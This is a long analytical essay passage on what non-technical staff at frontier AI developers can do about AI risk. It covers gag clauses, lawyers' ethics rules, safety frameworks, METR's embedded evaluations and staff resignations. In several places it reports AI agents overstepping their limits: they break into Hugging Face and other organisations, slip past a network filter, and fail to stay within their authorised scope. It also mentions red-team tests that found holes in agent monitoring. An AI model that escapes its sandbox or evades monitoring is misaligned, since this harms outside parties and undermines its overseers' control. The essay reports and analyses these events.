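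On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left, and Google has removed the lifelong part from new employees' contracts. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori's resignation with the change. But existing contracts stay as they are, so current staff have to trust a promise that Google could withdraw.

British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so parts of the clause may never have been enforceable. The clause could still silence people who don't know this or can't afford to test it against Google in court. One employee thought that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Liguori's complaint was about current military contracts, not an AI catastrophe (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns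 in Protest of Pentagon Contract*), but the clause covered warnings about both.

Anthropic has used such agreements too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some departing employees had signed promises not to disparage the company. He said Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

At all three companies, a lawyer could have prevented much of the harm by adding a sentence that exempted safety concerns. The change would take an afternoon and cost the company almost nothing, and it might later allow the public to learn of a danger. This is one of the clearest ways an ordinary employment lawyer can reduce AI risk, even at a company they wouldn't otherwise want to help.

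Litigation can also discourage criticism. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plans to restructure, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, according to NBC News. One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy advocacy group. He said that a sheriff's deputy brought it to his home one evening, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, then a bill that Encode supported.

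Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and former general counsel, defended the subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. That question had some bearing on the lawsuit, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a safety bill. Answering such a demand takes time and money, which can hurt a group with a handful of employees even if a judge later narrows the demand. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

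Other lawyers have helped AI staff present their views in court. In March 2026, a lawyer helped employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, file a brief in federal court supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

### What a company lawyer may reveal

An in-house lawyer has much less freedom than a researcher to disclose that executives plan to release a model that has failed a test in the company's safety framework. The researcher could resign and write about it, at some legal risk.

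Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 1.13, an in-house lawyer's client is the company itself, not its chief executive, its staff or the public. If the lawyer knows that someone at the company is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial harm, the lawyer must normally tell someone more senior and, if necessary, the board. Since SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the planned release could well meet this test. The lawyer would then have a professional duty to raise the matter, unlike a salesperson or recruiter.

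If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, Rule 1.13 lets the lawyer tell outsiders, but only as much as is necessary to prevent substantial injury to the company. Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, covers danger to everyone else. It lets a lawyer reveal a client's information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The official comment counts later harm as reasonably certain if the threat is present and substantial, as when a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply.

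It is much easier to show that water is poisoned than that an AI model will kill people. If Hubinger is right that the chance of human extinction within a decade is more than 10%, the danger is appalling, but few lawyers would risk their licence by calling extinction reasonably certain.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is stricter still. A lawyer there may reveal confidential information only to prevent a criminal act that is likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. Releasing a dangerous model may not qualify, because it could be reckless without being a crime, and SB 53 carries only civil penalties. California lawyers also may not reveal confidential information to outsiders just to protect the company from injury. Because Anthropic sold shares to the public, federal rules also let lawyers who work on its securities filings report some violations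 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but those rules concern financial harm to the company or its investors.

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality continues after the lawyer leaves the company. Shaya Zarkesh could write publicly about how Anthropic changed its mind on keeping customers' data, but a lawyer who had advised on that decision generally couldn't, even years later. Laws that protect employees who report dangers don't clearly release lawyers from this duty.

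Lawyers have more freedom to object inside the company than in public. Rule 2.1 allows them to give moral as well as legal advice, so a lawyer who has to approve a gag clause can also tell managers that it is wrong. Under Rule 1.16, a lawyer can usually resign over a fundamental disagreement, but can rarely explain the resignation in public, so it puts less pressure on the company than a researcher's would. Someone who wants to join a developer mainly to be able to warn the world if things go wrong would probably be better off in a different job there.

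## Whether commercial success has bought safety so far

OpenAI has sold access to frontier models since 2020 and Anthropic since 2023, so outsiders can now compare each side's predictions with what the companies did. If a careful developer's success makes AI safer, its rivals should have copied its safety measures, and it should have given up income to avoid danger and supported laws that bind it. If commercial work mostly feeds a race, companies should have weakened their promises as competition grew, and their models should have improved faster. All of this has happened to some extent. People who judge each job by its tasks would expect roughly this mixed record, but their view is consistent with almost any record that isn't very one-sided.

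### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to hold back any model that was too risky for the safeguards then in place. OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR's *Featured Research* lists a comparison of twelve published frameworks. (METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and has advised developers on these policies.)

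Anthropic probably sped this up, but others were pushing for it too. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own case for such policies within days of Anthropic's, according to METR's *Updates*. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI summit it held that November, and at a second summit in Seoul the next May, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. Anthropic had very little revenue in 2023, so a strong model and good researchers seem to have been enough to set the example. The episode is moderately good evidence that a developer near the frontier can spread a norm, but hardly any evidence that it needs a large sales team to do so.

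Anthropic later loosened some of its promises. In 2023 it had said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without doing everything it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. By then the policy described which capabilities would require the fourth level, but not the detailed tests for early warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The lapse was small, and a document linked from Anthropic's website discussed the change, but the change took effect just as the promise would have started to matter.

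Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped a much bigger promise, which was to pause development if Anthropic didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In June Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI had given itself similar leeway when it changed its framework in 2025.

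This is strong evidence for race dynamics. The two companies made their most demanding promises depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic did so in a year when its revenue grew enormously. If commercial success made a careful company freer to act alone, we would expect Anthropic's promises to have become less dependent on competitors.

There is a reasonable defence of version 3.0. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise first, and Holden Karnofsky's argument suggests that a lone pause would mostly help less careful rivals. In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more through regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety work. METR, which has reviewed parts of these reports, concluded in May that one section of the first report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided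 little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). Outsiders couldn't have made that criticism if Anthropic had published nothing, but a critical review doesn't prevent Anthropic from releasing a model.

The roadmap has produced at least one useful result. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic reported a prototype in October 2026 that checks whether the answers its service gives come from a particular model. During an agreed pause, inspectors could use tools like this to confirm that a data centre was serving an old model instead of training a new one. Anthropic runs the prototype on its live service, so having customers helps. But Amodo Design, a British hardware lab, has built a pilot for the same purpose. Its chief executive estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on the problem, which suggests that the leading developers haven't put much of their money into it.

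### Pauses, delays and a withheld model

Companies' sacrifices are better evidence than their promises. OpenAI's sacrifices began after July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing its Astra model on 3 September, while the question of the model's safety was still open.

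OpenAI paused again later that month, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that this time the company halted most work in which its most capable models used tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a finished model costs more than a short training pause, because the company has already paid to build it.

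After its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. It has since delayed the main pretraining run for its next frontier model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and later stages build on it.

A company that cared only about profit might have done some of this. Customers don't want software that attacks strangers, and both companies were facing investigations and preparing to sell shares. The withheld model and the short pauses are therefore only moderate evidence of real caution. Anthropic's delayed run is harder to explain as damage control, because it affects a model that doesn't exist yet. The delay will hurt Anthropic much more if it lasts long enough for a rival to get ahead.

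These events give little support to the idea that one careful company leads the others to act more carefully. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, more than three weeks before Dario Amodei's essay calling on the industry to slow down, and an accident seems to have prompted it rather than Anthropic's example. OpenAI also published its perplexity losses, which Shaya Zarkesh considers an olive branch, even though critics of the industry tend to trust OpenAI less than Anthropic. If OpenAI is willing to take steps like these, Anthropic has a weaker case for staying ahead no matter what.

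Money may have made the sacrifices easier, since a rich company can survive a delay that would ruin a smaller one. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have large compute bills, so their pauses don't show whether growth makes it easier or harder for a developer to pause.

### Outside evaluators

In his essay, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would match it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove some material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models work.

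This is the best recent evidence for a race to the top, because a rival publicly promised to copy a measure soon after one company adopted it. Altman had other reasons to agree, though. OpenAI badly needed to restore trust after the Hugging Face hack, and promising to give outsiders free access to the office is much easier than doing it.

An earlier case is similarly ambiguous. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its staff to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it published the results of a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it also had a far more pressing reason to have its monitoring checked, since its agents had recently escaped from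 a test.

AI companies' sales didn't fund METR's risk assessments. METR takes no payment for them, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The companies contributed access and staff time, which nobody else could have provided. METR's list of evaluations covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers, but no named Google model, although Google is richer than either American company on the list. How much access a company gives seems to depend more on its managers than on its income.

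### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had already begun a separate investigation at Anthropic into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as calling its access unprecedented, although Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

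METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was very uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

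METR was confident that the extra speed didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up was due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that use of AI. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, not doing the research by itself, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

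The finding complicates the argument that commercial staff speed up AI mainly by bringing in revenue that pays for bigger training runs. Revenue still matters, because compute has to keep growing just to maintain the old pace, and running thousands of AI assistants is expensive. But most of the recent speedup seems to come from how researchers use Claude, so engineers who make Claude better at coding may speed up research more directly than salespeople do.

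There are several reasons to doubt the estimate:

- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much better the models are at other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged this.
- Progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, as Bot Mutiny notes. Including every developer's models gave 1.4.
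- Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, since people gave quick answers and one person's productivity isn't the company's.

The 1.4 figure may be the most relevant to the race, because the acceleration argument is about the whole field. However, METR had seen Anthropic's unreleased models and probably not its rivals', so 1.4 could be too low. Including those models raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. The 1.4 figure could also become too low if AI systems take over more of the research. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its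 mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. The last run ended in September or October, around the time Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, or soon afterwards. Anthropic therefore kept up its own pace while it waited for others. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because he was asking for a joint slowdown and the run may have started before his essay.

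Readers can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and how far its conclusions depended on the missing material, but it couldn't restore it.

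Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a good one for anyone worried about acceleration, but both are reasons to hide the same facts, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

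METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the speed-up overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

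The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of research as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing her own investigation, thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been passed by the time the findings came out. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

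The investigation supports both sides. It is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic is speeding up AI research, and the August report is moderate evidence that a careful company will describe its own speed in a flattering way. But outsiders learned of both because Anthropic gave METR access, which it had started planning before the summer's accidents. Warning the world from the frontier was one of the main things Anthropic said it would do, and here it partly did so.

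### What the companies asked governments for

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on regulation. In March OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, while it was still a bill. OpenAI didn't, and asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead.

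SB 53 is the best evidence that a commercial developer can help pass safety laws, but Anthropic's influence was probably modest. Anthropic announced its support on 8 September 2025, less than a week before the final vote. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that other companies and trade groups were still lobbying against the bill, and that legislators had just removed the requirement for independent audits. It adds that without audits, the authorities would depend almost entirely on insiders to learn that a company had broken its promises. Anthropic may have helped more by showing for two years that a company could publish a safety framework and still grow.

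The companies' money has also gone into elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* doubts that such groups change many election results. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, which it now earns in less than three hours, to a group that supports AI safety rules. A small nonprofit couldn't have given so much, so this is one of the few cases in which commercial success clearly paid for work on safety policy. But if the industry's growth also pays for opponents of such rules, the net effect on the law could easily be negative.

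In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it. Albergotti thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. SB 53 doesn't fit Sacks's accusation well, because its heaviest duties apply to companies as large as Anthropic and not to small competitors.

The draft federal bill that Rob Wiblin attacked, which leaked in autumn 2026, fits it better. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, an existing proposal. He thought passing the draft wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law.

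Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the bill in a longer list of complaints. He also objected to the end of the pledge to pause and to a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Another complaint concerned a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted that claim.

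Amodei answered with his own list, which included supporting SB 53, delaying the Mythos model, refusing the Pentagon's terms, declining to sell to Chinese companies and backing limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot by making these choices, though he thought circumstances had forced several of them.

On balance, Anthropic's lobbying moderately supports the view that a careful developer can improve the law, although the 2026 draft is serious evidence against it. OpenAI's record supports that view less, even though the company called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. That call will matter less than what OpenAI accepts when Congress writes the details.

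### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had worked there for two years, partly on how to price its models. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in which several researchers responsible for safeguards publicly left leading developers.

Hitzig explained her decision in the New York Times. She didn't object to all advertising, and accepted that AI is expensive to run. She worried that advertisers could manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs. OpenAI had said it would label its advertisements and that they wouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers. She thought the first advertisements would probably follow those rules, but that the company would have strong reasons to loosen the rules once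 it depended on the income. She compared this to Facebook, which had made promises about privacy and later weakened them.

Her resignation is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because she was forecasting the effect of OpenAI's incentives, and manipulative advertising is a very different danger from losing control of an AI system. But she described the same mechanism that critics see in the safety frameworks, where a company sincerely makes a rule and then comes to rely on income that the rule threatens. Anthropic promised that month to keep Claude free of advertisements. That promise was easier for a company that earns most of its money from businesses, so it may reflect Anthropic's customer base more than its principles. A finance or sales employee could do some good by steering a company towards income that doesn't conflict with its safety rules.

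### How independent raters compare the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the best-known safety ratings of AI companies. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire for the companies. The indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Eight outside experts then graded each company in each area.

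Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In that July's edition, Anthropic's overall grade had also been a C+, but OpenAI's had been a C and Google DeepMind's a C−.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The two raters agree on which companies do best but not on whether Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta, so small differences in these scores mean little.

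The grades modestly support the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, though its lead over OpenAI is smaller than Anthropic's supporters might expect. They don't support the claim that any developer is careful enough. Money alone doesn't seem to explain the grades, because Meta makes enormous profits and did badly. The improvement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind is consistent with a race to the top, but the companies also had new laws to prepare for, and they may simply have published more documents for the experts to read.

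These ratings came out before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and before the hacks and pauses of 2026. They also depend mostly on what companies disclose, so a developer that published a good policy and quietly ignored it could outscore one that took sensible precautions but wrote little about them.

### What would have happened otherwise

This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if a particular company had never existed. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or lost the same arguments there and left for universities. Its customers might have bought from OpenAI or Google, or waited a year to buy anything. METR might have persuaded another developer to publish the first safety framework in early 2024. Each of these guesses is plausible, and depending on which are right, Anthropic's overall effect could be very good or very bad.

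Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in much more than their success. Anthropic was founded by people who were already worried about AI, so its revenue may not be the cause of its caution. The companies also influence each other. If Anthropic's success made OpenAI move faster and its safety research made OpenAI more careful, an outsider couldn't separate the two effects in OpenAI's behaviour.

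Timing can give weak evidence of a company's influence on its rivals. If one company adopts a costly safety measure and its rivals soon do the same, with no accident or new law to explain the change, the first company probably deserves some credit. The events of 2026 are hard to interpret because a major hack, several government investigations and a call for a slowdown all happened within about three months.

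Some future observations would be more informative:

| View | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer's success makes AI safer | Rivals copy a costly measure before an accident or a law forces them to; the share of compute spent on safety rises with revenue | The developer ends a delay once a rival gets ahead; it loosens its rules as its models approach a threshold |
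| Commercial work speeds up a dangerous race | New investors and competitors follow each commercial success; companies make up for pauses by going faster afterwards | Several developers slow down together and stay slow while their sales keep growing |
| Each job depends on its tasks | Security or safety staff prevent serious harm at a company that is careless in other ways | Executives at most companies regularly undo or take back what such staff achieve |

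Anthropic could make the first row much easier to judge by regularly publishing the share of compute it spends on safety, as it did for a single week in July 2026. As a listed company, it now has to publish its revenue every quarter, so a few more of these figures would show whether safety work is growing with sales.

OpenAI may face a clearer test. 80,000 Hours reports that Paul Christiano, who thinks developers should probably slow down now, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If the Foundation's safety committee used its power to block a profitable release that OpenAI's managers wanted, and the managers complied, that would be good evidence that a developer under heavy commercial pressure can still be stopped from within.

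## What staff can change from inside, and how the job changes them

Staff at a frontier developer have overturned a decision by its directors once, after OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, and Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left. Altman returned within five days.

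Since 95% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter threatening to leave, most of its lawyers, recruiters and accountants must have signed too. OpenAI could have replaced any one of them, but not all in a week, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat believable. Non-technical staff therefore have real power when nearly everyone acts together and has somewhere else to go.

In this case employees used it against the board, whose job was to keep the company's leaders in check. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Nobody can tell how many signed for the money and how many out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

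Only about 40 people didn't sign. According to Transformer, they apparently included Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Leopold Aschenbrenner, all known for their concern about AI safety (though Leike called on the board to resign). All four had left by the following May. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Later in 2024, Kokotajlo said that about 16 of the company's roughly 30 researchers on the safety of very advanced AI remained. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he said those who had left hadn't coordinated and were "individually giving up".

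Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research the company considered fit to publish. If he is right, non-technical employees changed OpenAI through ordinary meetings and edits, though for the worse in his view. A press officer could presumably use the same influence to help get an awkward safety paper published.

### Letters and organising

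In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, so that it could be slowed if necessary. The letter doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

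One copy of the letter has 1,171 signatories. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of everyone working at frontier developers, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 people. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that at least 394 signatories worked at OpenAI.

There doesn't seem to be a public breakdown of the letter's signatories by job. None of the first 20 people listed on its website gives a job in law, sales, finance, recruiting or operations. The closest are probably Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of public benefit. The list starts with famous names, so plenty of lawyers and accountants could be further down. A breakdown would be useful because managers would learn something if their sales teams supported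 a slowdown as strongly as their researchers did.

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that, in response to the letter, OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement, while Meta declined to comment. Agreeing was easy for a company because the signatories asked the government to act and asked nothing specific of employers. This was hardly a case of staff confronting management, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed.

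The signatories also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another developer, thought the letter was useful mainly because it let everyone know that others saw a possible need to coordinate. Knowing this may matter more to an operations manager than to a chief scientist, because someone with little standing takes less risk in raising a worry when a thousand colleagues have already signed a letter about it.

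Google staff have also made direct demands of the company, with mixed results. In 2018, employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google eventually said it wouldn't renew the contract. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked its chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Google went ahead with its Pentagon deal, and in May staff at DeepMind in the UK decided to unionise. The 2026 campaign may have failed because Google's competitors were by then signing similar deals, so a refusal would have put it at a greater disadvantage than in 2018.

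Unions are rare in this kind of work. Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, puts membership at 1.3% in American professional and technical services, compared with 6% in the private sector. The usual explanation is that tech workers are well paid and identify with their company's mission. She adds that identifying with the mission can also help organisers, because people who believed in it feel betrayed when the company seems to abandon it.

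A newer group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced it in September 2026. She told people at AI companies to ask whether they should leave and, if they stayed, how to use their leverage. The coalition doesn't seem to have published membership figures, and it is not yet known to have changed a company's decision.

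According to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in the same report, the companies feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Lawyers are well placed to work on this obstacle, since American companies can ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A competition lawyer at OpenAI or Anthropic who prepared a good request would remove one of the reasons executives have for waiting, and could do so without resigning or taking a public stand.

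### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention than any of these letters. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His resignation post had over 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing to be first.

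That week, employees at several companies urged executives to pause, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and senators from both parties called for investigations. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and over a thousand employees had signed the July letter. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Coxon probably affected the timing and the publicity more than he affected what executives believed.

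Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic more quietly that February. In two years there, he had studied why models flatter their users and had built and deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his widely shared resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues but wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had described those pressures in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

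Sharma didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular bad decision, so he left no specific claim for outsiders to check or for the company to act on. His last day was 9 February, about two weeks before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. There is no sign that his departure made the company reconsider, or that he left in protest at that change.

Sofia Liguori's resignation, which exposed Google's lifelong ban on criticism, is the easiest to connect to a result. Lawyers, recruiters and accountants are often well placed to find problems of that kind, such as an unfair contract or a budget that doesn't match a public promise. They can have more influence by exposing one of these problems than by giving a general warning about superintelligence, which the public would rather hear from someone who trains the models.

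### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all safety researchers. About three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

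Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says a manager told him OpenAI was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models were thinking. Balesni was working with other companies on a joint commitment to preserve that ability. Korbak and colleagues say Balesni had discussed this work with directors and senior executives and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

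OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It didn't say what the breach was, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but he allows that the company may have had a good reason.

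The researchers asked OpenAI to go ahead with embedding outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to write clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it supported outside evaluators and monitorability, and was finalising contracts with evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He expects employees to speak less freely because they can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals. That would be bad for safety even if OpenAI had sound reasons for the dismissals.

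Wang's account is a warning for non-technical staff. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Recruiters, lawyers, executive assistants and chiefs of staff handle other people's confidential messages every day, so they have more chances to make such a mistake, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a dismissal over one was fair or a pretext.

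Nearly everyone in these recent cases was a researcher, including Coxon, Sharma and the three people OpenAI fired. The clearest exception is a senior safety executive who reportedly ran product policy at OpenAI, which also fired her, in January 2026. A few weeks earlier, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

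There is very little evidence on how developers treat a salesperson or an operations manager who speaks up. They probably have less protection than the researchers did. The three researchers were well known in their field, and OpenAI publicly answered their letter within about a day. A payroll manager in the same position might get no answer. Someone the company can easily replace has more influence if they persuade colleagues first and raise the concern as a group, ideally one that includes a researcher or a senior manager.

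### Whom the law protects

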